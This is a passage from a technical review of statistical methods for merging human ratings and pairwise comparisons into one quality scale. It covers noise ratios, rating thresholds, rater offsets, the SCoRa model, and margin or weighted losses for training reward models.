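Zerman, Hulusic and colleagues, in *The Relation Between MOS and Pairwise Comparisons*, tested whether average ratings are linear in the qualities fitted to pairwise comparisons. They used 60 compressed videos made from five originals. In one experiment, 15 participants rated every video from 0 to 100 against its original. In another, 15 participants chose the better of two videos. When participants compared only versions of the same original, average ratings and fitted qualities had a correlation of 0.925. The relation was nearly linear for each original, but its slope ranged from 5.6 to 9.4 rating points per unit of fitted quality.

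When the researchers then added comparisons between different originals, the correlation rose to 0.979 and the variance of the slopes fell from 2.80 to 0.64. Much of the variation in slope therefore came from poorly linked comparisons, not from people using the rating scale differently for each scene. When comparisons are made only within prompts, the fitted gaps can likewise be stretched differently from one prompt to the next, and a single $a$ will then look wrong even if raters are consistent.

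Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues fitted the joint model to these videos and found a noise ratio of 1.5. Adding the ratings barely changed the scale, which had a correlation of 0.997 with the scale from comparisons alone. They attribute this to the ratings being noisier, but the ratings and comparisons already agreed so well that no combination of them could have changed the scale much.

Their larger test used TID2013, a collection of 3,000 distorted versions of 25 photographs. The original comparisons were only between versions of the same photograph, so the researchers had already collected 15,000 more to link the 25 sets. For the joint model, 21 people also rated 175 of the images. The noise ratio was 1.24, and the joint scale had a correlation of 0.999 with the scale from comparisons alone. This correlation is little evidence of how much a rating is worth, because the data included only about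 3,700 ratings, against more than 500,000 comparisons.

Comparisons were faster than ratings in both studies. On TID2013, a rating took 7.7 seconds and a comparison 3.4, including the time spent looking. For the videos, the decision took 6.1 seconds for a rating and 1.2 for a comparison, but everyone first watched for 10 seconds, so a rating took only about 1.4 times as long in total. Long answers from a language model are more like the videos, since annotators must read them before they can judge.

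### When ratings are the less noisy label

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also reanalysed four tasks with known answers, from experiments by Shah and colleagues. The errors below are root-mean-square errors, so lower is better.

| Task | Noise ratio $c$ | Ratings | Comparisons | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 0.91 | 0.258 | 0.304 | 0.189 |
| Ages of people in photographs | 0.76 | 0.442 | No common scale | 0.388 |
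| Pitch of piano notes | 1.74 | 0.602 | 0.316 | 0.334 |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 0.81 | 0.785 | 0.953 | 0.892 |

Ratings were less noisy in three of the four tasks. People can estimate an age or a distance as a number. Few can name the frequency of a note, but most can hear which of two notes is higher. Comparisons were usually quicker to collect, but for spelling mistakes they took almost twice as long in total as ratings, perhaps because people had to check two texts.

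The Age dataset is the most similar to the usual reward modeling setting. Its comparisons split the photographs into separate groups, with no comparisons between groups, so they could not put all the photographs on one scale. People had rated photographs in every group, and the joint model used those ratings to place the groups on a common scale. Adding the comparisons reduced the error from 0.442 with ratings alone to 0.388.

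For piano notes and spelling, the joint model did worse than a model trained on only the better type of label, despite having more data. With the right weights, that should not happen on average. It may be chance, since each task is a single dataset. The errors in one type of label may also have been systematic. If most people misjudge the same item in the same direction, more labels don't cancel the mistake, and $c$ doesn't capture it because it measures only the scatter.

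A newer study, *Rating or comparing?* (Gaudreau, Persaud and Tanrikulu, 2026), found little difference in noise between ratings and comparisons. In it, 36 people did both tasks on 58 videos of falling objects, judging how expected each outcome was. The two scales were strongly correlated and about equally reliable, and comparisons were only slightly better at separating expected from unexpected outcomes.

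### Reading the noise ratio

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues suggest estimating $c$ in a pilot study, then collecting ratings if it is below 1 and comparisons if it is above 1. This rule is too simple, because a comparison records only which item came out ahead, while two ratings also record by how much. For two items of nearly equal quality, one comparison estimates the gap with a variance of 3.45, and one rating of each item estimates it with a variance of $2.20\,c^2$. These variances are equal at $c = 1.25$. In TID2013, $c$ was 1.24, so a comparison gave about as much information as a pair of ratings. Comparisons had the advantage there because they were faster, taking 3.4 seconds each, while a pair of ratings took 15.4 seconds.

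Simulations by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues support this. With 30 images and a noise ratio of 1.24, ten simulated people making comparisons for a total of 4,590 seconds reached an error of 0.200, while thirty people rating for a total of 6,930 seconds reached 0.220. The researchers then split the comparisons into two unconnected groups and added ratings, a fifth of which were missing. The joint model reached an error of 0.207 in nearly the same time as the connected comparisons, so the ratings made up for the missing links. However, the simulated raters followed the model exactly, with no offsets or curvature.

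The model also has no procedure for choosing which label to collect next, unlike the method in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026).

### Is the line straight at the ends?

On TID2013 the line fitted well except for a few of the worst images, which the comparisons placed lower than the ratings did. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) describes saturation at the bottom of the rating scale, which would produce this pattern. But the comparison scale is also least certain far from its anchor, where errors accumulate from one link to the next, so errors in that scale may also contribute to the mismatch.

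Mikhailiuk, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tested curves in *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* but kept the straight line. In the supplement, they report that a line explained 77% of the variance on TID2013 and 87% on LIVE, another image dataset. A quadratic raised each figure by 2 percentage points, and a cubic did no better than the quadratic. On LIVE, the cubic also reversed direction, so a better rating could imply a worse image.

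These overall fits depend mostly on the middle of the scale, but a developer choosing among good answers works near the top, where raters often have no higher score left to give. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, for example, people gave many answers the maximum rating of 7. When two excellent answers both get the maximum, the tie counts in the model as evidence that they are equally good. This brings their estimated qualities closer together, even when comparisons favour one of them.

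### Is the noise equal?

Case V assumes the same noise for every comparison, but comparing two different scenes ought to be harder than comparing two versions of one. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tested this with ten groups of six images. They fixed the noise of same-scene comparisons, estimated the noise of cross-scene comparisons, and found no significant difference between the two. Cross-scene comparisons also took only slightly longer, at 3.9 seconds against 3.3.

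The test had only ten groups and ten participants, so it could have missed a sizeable difference, and the researchers call Case V a pragmatic choice. The result still gives some support to the proposal by Sun and colleagues to compare answers to different prompts. That support is limited because two damaged photographs have far more in common than a limerick and a tax calculation.

### Are one person's labels independent?

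The rating likelihood treats every rating as an independent draw, although all of one rater's scores share an offset, so the model absorbs these offsets into the noise. Suppose raters are exactly as steady as people making comparisons, so that $c$ should be 1, but their offsets have a standard deviation of 0.77 units. The total noise is then $\sqrt{1.0484^2 + 0.77^2} = 1.30$, and the estimate of $c$ is 1.24. If everyone rated every item, the offsets would cancel in the gap between any two items, yet the model would still give the ratings less weight because of them.

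Comparisons by the same person also reflect that person's tastes, so they aren't independent. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk account for this in their confidence intervals by resampling whole participants rather than single judgements. This resampling doesn't correct the weights inside the likelihood, or the double counting when one person supplies both a rating and a comparison, as in HelpSteer2.

### A separate conversion for each rater

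The natural repair is to let the conversion depend on the rater $r$ and the time $t$:

$$a_r\,y_{irt} + b_{rt} = q_i + \varepsilon_{irt}.$$

This slope converts ratings to quality, the reverse of the stretch described earlier. A rater who bunches scores together, giving a 3.5 to an item of quality 4 and a 3 to an item of quality 3, needs a slope of 2 and a shift of −3. The noise can also vary by rater. *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (Li et al., 2020) gives each rater a bias and an inconsistency, which in effect subtracts the bias and gives steadier raters more weight. The method helped most in difficult conditions such as crowdsourcing. *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025), a video dataset with ratings for only some of its items, combines a bias term for each rater with a Bradley–Terry version of the joint model.

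Comparisons can identify the shifts because they are free of offsets. Take the strict rater who gave summary G a 3 and the lenient rater who gave summary H a 4. If 75% of people prefer G, then G is 1 unit better, and with a slope of 1 the conversion must satisfy

$$(3 + b_{\text{strict}}) - (4 + b_{\text{lenient}}) = 1.$$

The two shifts therefore differ by 2, which is exactly the difference between the raters' offsets. Neither person had to rate the other's item.

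This works only if comparisons connect items that different people rated. If one person rates every answer to a prompt and all comparisons stay within prompts, a higher shift for that rater fits the data as well as higher quality for all the answers they rated. Splitting each prompt's answers between two raters, or having both rate some of them, removes this ambiguity. To estimate a rater's slope, that person must have rated at least two items of different quality that comparisons connect.

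Estimating drift requires data that link different time periods. Repeated ratings of old items can provide these links, as can side-by-side comparisons of old answers with new ones, because a person's current standard applies equally to both. Uto assumes that each shift lies near the previous one, but this only smooths the estimates. Estimating a separate shift for every rater and week also requires more data, so most projects would do better to start with one shift per rater and add drift only if repeated items show it.

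### Merging four datasets

Mikhailiuk and colleagues used the model to build UPIQ, a collection of 4,159 images from four datasets. Three of the four had only ratings, on different scales. They gave each dataset its own $a$, $b$ and $c$, and fixed the score of every undamaged original at 0. The fit used 571,215 comparisons and 27,676 ratings. Only 6,000 of the comparisons were new. These came from 20 participants and linked images within and across the datasets.

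To check the result, the researchers held out some of the comparisons between datasets. Differences on the merged scale had an average rank correlation of 0.71 with how often people chose each image, against 0.56 for an earlier method that aligned datasets using automatic quality measures. For pairs at least 1 unit apart, the scale matched the majority's choice 97% of the time.

They also tried to avoid collecting the new comparisons by training a neural network on all four sets of scores, with one shared quality scale and a separate linear conversion for each dataset. On pairs from different datasets, the network's shared quality scores had a rank correlation of only 0.27 with people's choices. Without labels linking the datasets, a shared network and separate conversions were not enough to put them on a common scale.

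The good results are also partly due to the choice of datasets. Mikhailiuk and colleagues left out another candidate dataset because differences between its published ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.27 with new comparisons of the same images. Their participants could flip between an image and its original, which made small compression faults easier to see. The two experiments may have measured somewhat different qualities, a mismatch that no choice of $a$, $b$ and $c$ can correct.

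### Comparing only what ratings leave tied

*Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (Mahmoudpour, Farias and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings to decide which comparisons to collect. A light field is a grid of views of one scene and takes much longer to inspect than a photograph. Fifty people rated 144 damaged light fields against the originals as the same, slightly worse, worse or much worse. Each person then compared up to 200 pairs in which they had rated both light fields "slightly worse" or both "worse".

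The researchers turned each person's ratings into comparisons instead of using the linear conversion. The higher-rated item counted as the winner, and tied items got half a win each unless a real comparison was available to replace the tie. They then fitted a Case V model to the resulting counts to get the final scores. This method avoids assuming that the rating categories are evenly spaced, but it discards the size of each difference and makes the data seem to contain more information than they do. For a scene with 19 damaged versions, one person's 19 ratings become 171 comparisons.

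The added comparisons hardly changed the overall order, which had a rank correlation of 0.984 with the order from ratings alone, but they helped with the close pairs. Mahmoudpour and colleagues predicted each person's choices from everyone else's labels. Across 9,378 choices, the average log-likelihood rose from −1.123 with ratings alone to −1.062 with both labels, and it improved for all eight scenes.

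Both figures are still worse than −0.693, the score of a model that gives every choice a probability of one half. The scores helped order the close pairs but greatly overstated how reliably people could tell them apart. Selection probably explains part of this, because people compared only the pairs they themselves had failed to separate, while the scale reflects how well everyone separates them. A reward model trained on such scores could learn the right order and still be far too confident about close answers.

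## Rating categories as thresholds in a joint Bradley–Terry model

A linear map from rating to quality suits a slider, but if a form has only a few categories, the steps in quality between them may be uneven. Raman and Joachims (2014) point this out for letter grades in *Methods for Ordinal Peer Grading*.

The numbers assigned to the categories can even change which answer looks better. Suppose answer V gets two 3s and answer W gets a 2 and a 4, so both average 3. If the analyst codes the same five categories as 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7, W has the higher average, 4 to 3. With the codes 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7, V has the higher average, 5 to 4. All three codings keep the categories in order, and nothing on the rating form shows which is right.

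### A rating as a range of qualities

An ordered-category model treats a rating as a range on the latent scale instead of a point. Whoever rates an answer perceives its latent quality plus some noise. Four thresholds, $\tau_1 < \tau_2 < \tau_3 < \tau_4$, cut the scale into five ranges, and the rating is the number of the range in which the perceived quality falls. With logistic noise,

$$P(\text{rating} = k \mid q) = \sigma(\tau_k - q) - \sigma(\tau_{k-1} - q), \qquad \tau_0 = -\infty,\ \tau_5 = \infty.$$

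This is the chance of falling below the top of range $k$, minus the chance of falling below its bottom.

Suppose the thresholds are −2.5, −1, 1 and 2.5. Answer A from the earlier example has a quality of 0.5, so its chances of falling below them are $\sigma(-3) = 4.7\%$, $\sigma(-1.5) = 18.2\%$, $\sigma(0.5) = 62.2\%$ and $\sigma(2) = 88.1\%$. Subtracting each from the next gives A's row in the table. S and T are two excellent answers.

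| Answer | Quality | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4.7% | 13.5% | 44.0% | 25.8% | 11.9% | 3.27 |
| B | −0.3 | 10.0% | 23.2% | 45.4% | 15.7% | 5.7% | 2.84 |
| S | 4.0 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 4.1% | 13.5% | 81.8% | 4.76 |
| T | 4.8 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 90.9% | 4.88 |

A leads B and T leads S by the same amount, 0.8, but the mean ratings differ by 0.43 points for A and B and by only 0.12 for S and T. Anyone who read rating points as distances would conclude that the two excellent answers, S and T, were much closer together than A and B.

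The slope of the log-probability determines how a rating moves a score during training. For a 3 it is $\sigma(\tau_2 - q) + \sigma(\tau_3 - q) - 1$, or −0.20 for answer A, so a 3 pulls A down towards the middle of its range. A win over B has a slope of +0.31, which pushes A up. If A and B each have a single 3 and A wins a single comparison, the likelihood is highest when A scores 1.2 above B, so the equal ratings limit the gap but still leave A ahead.

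A 5 always pushes the score up, and the higher the score, the smaller the push (0.18 for S and 0.09 for T). The rating means only that the quality probably lies above the top threshold, so two 5s are no longer strong evidence that two answers are equally good. However, an answer rated only 5 has no finite best estimate, and neither does an item that wins all its comparisons. A prior on the qualities solves both problems.

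### Ye and Doermann's joint model

Ye and Doermann, in *Active Sampling for Subjective Image Quality Assessment* (2014), joined category ratings to comparisons five years before Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues published their continuous model. They used Thurstone's Case V for the comparisons and assumed that ratings have the same noise, with standard deviation $s$ on each look at an image:

$$P(\text{rating}_i = k) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_k - q_i}{s}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_{k-1} - q_i}{s}\right).$$

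The joint likelihood multiplies these probabilities by those of the comparisons. Doubling the qualities, the thresholds and $s$ together leaves the likelihood unchanged, so Ye and Doermann set $s$ to $1/\sqrt{2}$. Adding the same constant to all the qualities and thresholds also leaves it unchanged, so they set the lowest threshold to 0. That leaves three thresholds to estimate on a five-point scale.

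The thresholds made the model hard to fit. A full Bayesian analysis would average over every plausible set of thresholds, which Ye and Doermann considered too much computation. They instead looked for the single set that makes the labels most probable after averaging over all possible image qualities. With 120 images, that average is a 120-dimensional integral with no closed form. They approximated it with Laplace's method, which finds the most probable qualities and replaces the distribution around them with a normal distribution of the same curvature. They handled unanimous pairs separately by adding a small constant to every zero count.

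In their sampling experiments, Ye and Doermann did not estimate the remaining three thresholds but set them to 1, 2 and 3, because the results barely changed and the code ran faster. This spaced the middle categories equally, which they had objected to earlier. Their model still differed from a plain average because the lowest and highest categories had no outer limit.

They also collected 6,000 ratings and 35,700 comparisons from online workers, enough to fit the joint scale thoroughly. The resulting scale correlated at 0.978 with published laboratory ratings of the same images. But this is weak evidence for the rating half of the model, because the comparisons had about 60 times the total weight of the ratings, although there were only six times as many. Before fitting, they rescaled the counts so that each image's 50 ratings had a total weight of 1, as did the five comparisons of each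 pair, and there were 7,140 pairs but only 120 images.

### Thresholds for each rater

Ye and Doermann gave everyone the same thresholds. The graded response model, which Samejima introduced in 1969 for tests and questionnaires, gives each question its own. In a version for raters that Uto and Ueno (2018), in *Empirical comparison of item response theory models with rater's parameters*, review, each rater $j$ has a separate set:

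$$P(\text{rating}_{ij} > k) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(q_i - \tau_{jk})\big).$$

The slope $\alpha$ is higher when ratings are less noisy. In their illustration, one rater has thresholds of −2.5, 0, 1 and 3, and a second has thresholds of −3, −2, 0.5 and 2. The second rater's thresholds are lower by 0.5 to 2 units, so this rater is more lenient at every step, but no single offset describes the difference. The second rater also gives many 3s, because the range for a 3 is 2.5 units wide, compared with 1 unit for the first rater.

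Uto and Ueno used simulations to measure how accurately such models recover their parameters. They compared the version with separate thresholds to a many-facet Rasch model with one severity per rater. They fitted each model to data generated from that same model. The errors are averages over the parameters for raters and for the tasks that students completed.

| Ratings per rater | Error with separate thresholds | Error with one severity |
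|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.073 | 0.070 |
| 500 | 0.119 | 0.069 |
| 250 | 0.161 | 0.096 |
| 150 | 0.189 | 0.103 |

The true thresholds varied between raters with a standard deviation of 0.5, so estimates with an error of 0.19 are still informative. Many reward datasets have fewer labels per person. HelpSteer2, for example, kept about 73 ratings per annotator on average. If the error scales with the inverse square root of the number of ratings, as it roughly does in the table, it would be about 0.27 for HelpSteer2. The simulation also made estimation easier by having every rater score every piece of work, which gave each student at least 25 ratings, while most answers in HelpSteer2 have three.

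Studies of questionnaires give similar numbers. *Sample Size Requirements for Estimation of Item Parameters* (Jiang, Wang and Weiss, 2016) found that 500 respondents were enough in most of its simulations. *A Monte Carlo simulation study of sample size requirements* (Ikeda, 2026) found that about 500 were enough to estimate people's latent scores from 30 questions, but recommends at least 1,000 for precise slopes. In reward modelling, answers correspond to respondents and raters to questions, so the equivalent design would have 30 people each rate the same 500 answers, which few developers would pay for.

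Separate thresholds are worth using when raters apply the scale in very different ways. Uto and Ueno also simulated data in which 60% of raters squeezed most of their scores into two categories, and separate thresholds reduced the error in the estimated abilities from 0.318 to 0.236. With a few hundred ratings per rater or fewer, it is safer to use one shared set of thresholds plus an offset for each rater, or separate thresholds with a prior that pulls them towards the average. Either way, the raters must overlap in what they rate. *Item response theory model highlighting rating scale of a rubric* recommends at least two raters for each person assessed, in combinations that change during the exam.

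### SCoRa: a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item

Under the logistic model, an answer gets a 5 with probability $\sigma(q - \tau_4)$, which is its Bradley–Terry probability of beating an item of quality $\tau_4$. If a form offers only "like" and "dislike", every rating is a comparison with the same imaginary item.

Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, build their model on this idea and call it SCoRa, for "Scoring from Comparisons and Ratings". The imaginary item has a quality $q_0$, which the model learns along with the rest. Let $u$ be the result of a comparison, positive if $i$ wins and larger for a stronger preference, and let $t$ be a rating coded so that 0 is neutral. Then

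$$P(u) \propto f(u)\, e^{u(q_i - q_j)}, \qquad P(t) \propto g(t)\, e^{t(q_i - q_0)}.$$

The function $f$ describes the distribution of people's judgements when two items are equally good, and $g$ describes the distribution of ratings for an item at the baseline. The analyst chooses both in advance. If $u$ can only be −1 or 1, and both values are equally likely when the items are equally good, then $i$ wins with probability $\sigma(2(q_i - q_j))$. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the quality scores doubled.

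For a five-point scale, suppose the ratings are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and an item at the baseline is equally likely to receive each one. An item 1 unit above the baseline then receives these ratings with probabilities of about 6%, 10%, 16%, 26% and 43%.

An item's quality can be a free number or a weighted sum of known features, $q_i = x_i^\top \beta$. The loss is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L} = {} & \frac{\lVert \beta \rVert^2}{2v_\beta} + \frac{q_0^2}{2v_0} + \sum_{\text{comparisons}} \big[K_f(q_i - q_j) - u\,(q_i - q_j)\big] \\ & + \sum_{\text{ratings}} \big[K_g(q_i - q_0) - t\,(q_i - q_0)\big].\end{aligned}$$

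The first two terms come from normal priors with variances $v_\beta$ and $v_0$. The functions $K_f$ and $K_g$ make the probabilities add up to 1. For example, $K_f(d)$ is the logarithm of the sum of $f(u)e^{ud}$ over all possible results $u$.

This loss has exactly one minimum. The second derivative of $K_f$ or $K_g$ is the variance of the label, which is never negative, so those terms are convex. The terms with $u$ and $t$ are linear, and the prior terms are strictly convex, so the sum is strictly convex. The priors also set the zero point of the quality scale. When every item has a free quality and the two prior variances are equal, the fitted qualities, including $q_0$, add up to 0.

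### What the guarantees cover

Fageot and colleagues prove that SCoRa is monotone. Raising an item's rating from a 3 to a 4 cannot shrink its lead over the baseline, and changing a comparison of A and B in A's favour cannot shrink A's lead over B. Adding a new rating, even a good one, can still lower an item's score, because the lead rises only when the new rating is higher than the model's expected rating. The item in the example, 1 unit above the baseline, has an expected rating of 0.45, so a new rating of 0.5 would raise its lead slightly and a 0 would lower it.

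The guarantee for ratings applies to an item's score relative to the baseline, not relative to other items. Suppose length is the only feature, one answer is twice as long as another, and the only label is a rating of the short answer. Raising that rating increases the model's weight on length, so the long answer's score rises twice as much as the short answer's.

Changing one label can move the scores only a limited distance under certain conditions. If every item has a free quality, all labels lie between −1 and 1 and the prior variances are 1, then adding, removing or altering one label moves the whole set of scores by a distance of at most 4. This bound is loose, since 4 units is four prior standard deviations. It also grows in proportion to the number of labels changed, so a careless annotator with 1,000 labels can still do a lot of damage. Smaller prior variances tighten the bound,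 but they also shrink the scores and make the model fit the data less closely. If the ratings have no upper limit, as with normally distributed noise, there is no bound.

SCoRa also keeps some of the equal spacing between ratings that thresholds avoid. Its loss depends on an item's ratings only through their number and sum, so answer V, rated 3 and 3, and answer W, rated 2 and 4, contribute identical terms. A threshold model can separate them if the ranges for the rating categories have unequal widths.

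### One baseline for every rater

In SCoRa, all ratings share the baseline $q_0$, whoever gave them. How much this matters depends on how many items each person rates.

Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, study the opposite case, in which each user has a personal threshold and ratings have no noise. Users agree on the true order of the items, and each user likes the items whose quality exceeds their threshold. A user rates two items differently only if their threshold falls between the two items' qualities, so if everyone had the same threshold, any number of users could only sort the items into two groups. Different thresholds make a finer ranking possible, but Villemaud and colleagues prove that a near-perfect ranking of $n$ items takes on the order of $n^2$ users. With 100 items and 10,000 users whose thresholds are distributed like the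 items' qualities, any two rankings that fit the data differ by only about 2 places in total. Roughly 660 noise-free comparisons could sort the same items.

If each user gives a single rating, thresholds that vary from person to person can't be distinguished from noise around one shared threshold. Either way, an item further above the average threshold gets more likes. SCoRa's baseline is therefore harmless when every label comes from a different, randomly chosen person. It fails when the same few people rate many items, because each person's strictness shifts all their labels in the same direction and does not average out.

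The model can account for harsher and more lenient raters by giving each rater a separate imaginary item. Each rating is still a comparison between two items, so the loss stays convex. The separate items add one parameter per rater, which shifts that rater's whole scale without changing the spacing between categories. Fageot and colleagues have not tested this version. All their experiments, including those on how to split a labelling budget, use simulated labels and one imaginary item shared by all raters.

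### Rankings that only break ties

In a joint likelihood, enough comparisons can outweigh a rating. This cannot happen in the method Liu and colleagues designed for peer review, where reviewers both score and rank their papers. The ranking adjusts each score only within the range that rounds to the number the reviewer gave.

They start from three principles. The output is an adjusted score for each review, not a verdict on each paper, because the people who run a conference want to weigh the reviews themselves. Each adjusted score must stay within half a point of the original and follow that reviewer's ranking. Where these rules leave room, the score moves towards the average of all the reviews of the paper. If $z_{jp}$ is reviewer $j$'s original score for paper $p$, the adjusted scores $a_{jp}$ minimise

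$$\sum_{j,p} (a_{jp} - \bar a_p)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j,p} (a_{jp} - z_{jp})^2$$

subject to those limits, where $\bar a_p$ is the mean adjusted score for the paper. A ranked pair must end up at least 0.05 apart.

Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and one reviewer gives each of two papers a 7. The other two reviewers give the first paper 7 and 7, and the second paper 6 and 7. Without a ranking, the first reviewer's scores become 7.00 and 6.83. If that reviewer ranked the second paper higher, the scores become 6.89 and 6.94.

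Nobody knows the true unrounded scores, so Liu and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by merging neighbouring levels of the rounded scores. They run the method on the merged scores with different values of $\lambda$ and keep the value that best recovers the order of the scores before merging.

The test behind the 30% reduction in error used 426 papers from the 2017 ICLR machine learning conference, with three reviews each. Liu and colleagues treated the real scores from 1 to 10 as the truth and halved them to make a five-point scale. About 32% of pairs were then tied, and the method cut this to under 3.4%. The best alternative, which separated tied scores by rank without using other reviews, left between 8% and 23% tied, depending on how many papers each reviewer had.

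However, the conference had not collected rankings, so the researchers derived them from the original scores. Unlike real rankings, these always matched the order that the method had to recover. The reviewers were anonymous, so the researchers randomly assigned the reviews to invented reviewers.

The method would also work poorly on typical preference data. If someone gives A a 3 and B a 4 but prefers A, no set of adjusted scores satisfies both limits. The human labels from Bansal and colleagues include many such conflicts. A joint likelihood would treat them as noise and fit a compromise. The peer-review method also doesn't remove rater offsets, since no score can move by more than half a point, and it cannot score a paper that nobody has reviewed.

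### The joint loss with a neural reward

To score new answers, a developer replaces each free quality with the output of a network, $r_\theta(x,y)$. With shared thresholds and an offset $b_j$ for each rater, the joint loss is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L} = {} & -\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big) \\ & - \sum_{\text{ratings}} \log\Big[\sigma\big(\alpha(\tau_k - b_j - r_\theta(x,y))\big) - \sigma\big(\alpha(\tau_{k-1} - b_j - r_\theta(x,y))\big)\Big].\end{aligned}$$

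To keep the thresholds in order, the developer can learn the lowest threshold directly and define each higher one as the threshold below it plus a learned positive step, $\tau_k = \tau_{k-1} + e^{\delta_k}$.

The slope $\alpha$ has the same role as the noise ratio $c$ in the continuous model. When $\alpha = 1$, one rating is as noisy as one comparison, which includes the noise from judging two items, so $c$ is about $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41. The ratio of 1.24 that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found for images corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 1.14.

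As in the continuous model, the ratings fix the constant $c(x)$ for each prompt and leave only the overall zero point free. Setting $\tau_3$ to 0 and making the offsets average 0 fixes the zero point. A positive score then means that a typical rater would give the answer a 4 or a 5 more than half the time.

The comparisons fix the scale, because a score lead of 1 must mean a 73% chance of winning. This works only if some labels conflict. A large network may fit every label in its training set, and then scaling up all the scores and thresholds together always lowers the loss. Some form of regularisation has to prevent this. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which learns thresholds on the difference between two answers, adds a squared penalty on the thresholds to make training converge.

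SCoRa's proofs require scores that are linear in the parameters, so they do not apply to a full network. They apply to SCoRa's own loss if the developer trains only the network's final linear layer and freezes the rest, using the network's internal state as the features $x_i$. The loss then has one minimum again, but a higher rating for one answer can still raise another answer's score more than its own, as in the example with length.

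A network can also predict the probability of each rating directly, without thresholds, as in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026). The paper computes the chance that A beats B as the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. With the probabilities in the first table, A is higher 47% of the time, B is higher 24% of the time, and they tie 28% of the time. Leaving out ties, A wins 66% of the time, close to the 69% that Bradley–Terry gives for a lead of 0.8. But the loss counts ties as failures, so training on comparisons alone pushes winners towards the top rating and losers towards the bottom. The method therefore adds labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" to anchor the levels. It needs more outputs than a single score, but its predicted ratings can have two peaks, such as at 2 and 5, when people disagree about an answer. A single score with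 logistic noise and shared thresholds can produce two peaks only if the ratings between the peaks have narrow ranges, and then every answer of that quality would get the same two peaks.

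## Margins and weights taken from ratings

A joint likelihood gives every rating its own term in the loss. A simpler approach keeps the ordinary comparison loss and uses ratings only to measure how strong each preference is. This approach needs no thresholds, but only the difference between two ratings enters the loss, so the level of the ratings is lost and the constant $c(x)$ for each prompt remains undetermined.

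### Margin, weight and soft label

Let $\Delta = r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)$ be the winner's lead. A developer can subtract a margin $m$ from the lead, multiply the loss by a weight $w$, or replace the certain label "the winner is better" with a probability $p$, called a soft label:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} &= -\log \sigma(\Delta - m), \\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{weight}} &= -w \log \sigma(\Delta), \\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} &= -p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta).\end{aligned}$$

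Suppose A beat B and the model currently scores A 1 point higher than B. The force in the table is how strongly the loss pushes the two scores apart.

| Loss | Setting | Loss at a lead of 1 | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | $m = 0$ | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Margin | $m = 1$ | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Margin | $m = 3$ | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| Weight | $w = 3$ | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Soft label | $p = 0.95$ | 0.36 | 0.22 |
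| Soft label | $p = 0.65$ | 0.66 | −0.08 |

A margin of 1 cancels the lead of 1, so the loss is the same as for two equal scores with no margin. With a margin of 3, the same lead gives the same loss as a deficit of 2 with no margin.

At a lead of 1, a weight of 3 has nearly the same force as a margin of 3, but at other leads the two can differ widely. If the model has the order wrong by 3, the ordinary force is 0.95. The margin raises it only to 1.00, while the weight raises it to 2.86. If the model has the order right by 5, the ordinary force is 0.007. The weight raises it to 0.02 and the margin to 0.12. So a weight mostly makes the model correct its mistakes faster and sets no minimum lead, while a margin mostly keeps widening the lead in pairs the model already ranks correctly. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the weighted loss for graded preferences, compare it to showing the model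 the same pair several times.

A soft label sets a target for the lead instead of a minimum. If the label gives the preferred response a probability of $p$, the loss is lowest at a lead of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 2.9 for $p = 0.95$ and 0.6 for $p = 0.65$. In the last row of the table, the lead is above the target, so the loss pulls the scores together. *Beyond Binary Preferences* gives 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as typical values for four strengths of preference.

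The choice of loss can change which answer scores higher. Suppose one annotator calls A much better and two call B slightly better. With margins of 3 for "much better" and 1 for "slightly better", the best fit puts B ahead by 1.0, compared with 0.7 under the plain loss. With weights of 3 and 1, it puts A ahead by 0.4. With soft labels of 0.95 and 0.75, the answers are almost level. Under the margin loss, each comparison's gradient with respect to the score difference is at most 1 in magnitude, however strong the preference, while the weighted loss raises that limit to 3 for the strong preference.

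### A graded preference or two ratings

The strength of a preference can come from an annotator who sees both answers and says how much better one is, or from subtracting one answer's rating from the other's. Descriptions of the method often don't distinguish these sources. Lambert illustrates Meta's margin loss with answers rated 5 and 2, which give a margin of 3, but Meta's annotators stated the strength of each preference directly.

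Subtracting ratings brings back the problems that comparisons avoid. Summaries G and H from the earlier example differ by 1 in true quality. If the lenient rater scores G and the strict rater scores H, the margin is 3, and if they swap, it is −1. Setting negative margins to 0 doesn't solve this, because it leaves the exaggerated margins in place and raises the average from 1 to 1.5.

If one person rates both answers in the same sitting, the rater's offset cancels, but the margin still depends on how widely that person spreads scores and on the uneven gaps between rating categories. Someone who bunches scores together produces small margins for every pair, and two excellent answers that both get a 5 have a margin of 0 even if one is better.

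The losses also differ when two answers have equal ratings, because a margin of 0 leaves an ordinary comparison while a weight of 0 removes the pair from training. A developer who used the rating differences in HelpSteer2 as weights would therefore discard every preference between equally rated answers. Giving every pair a minimum weight avoids this.

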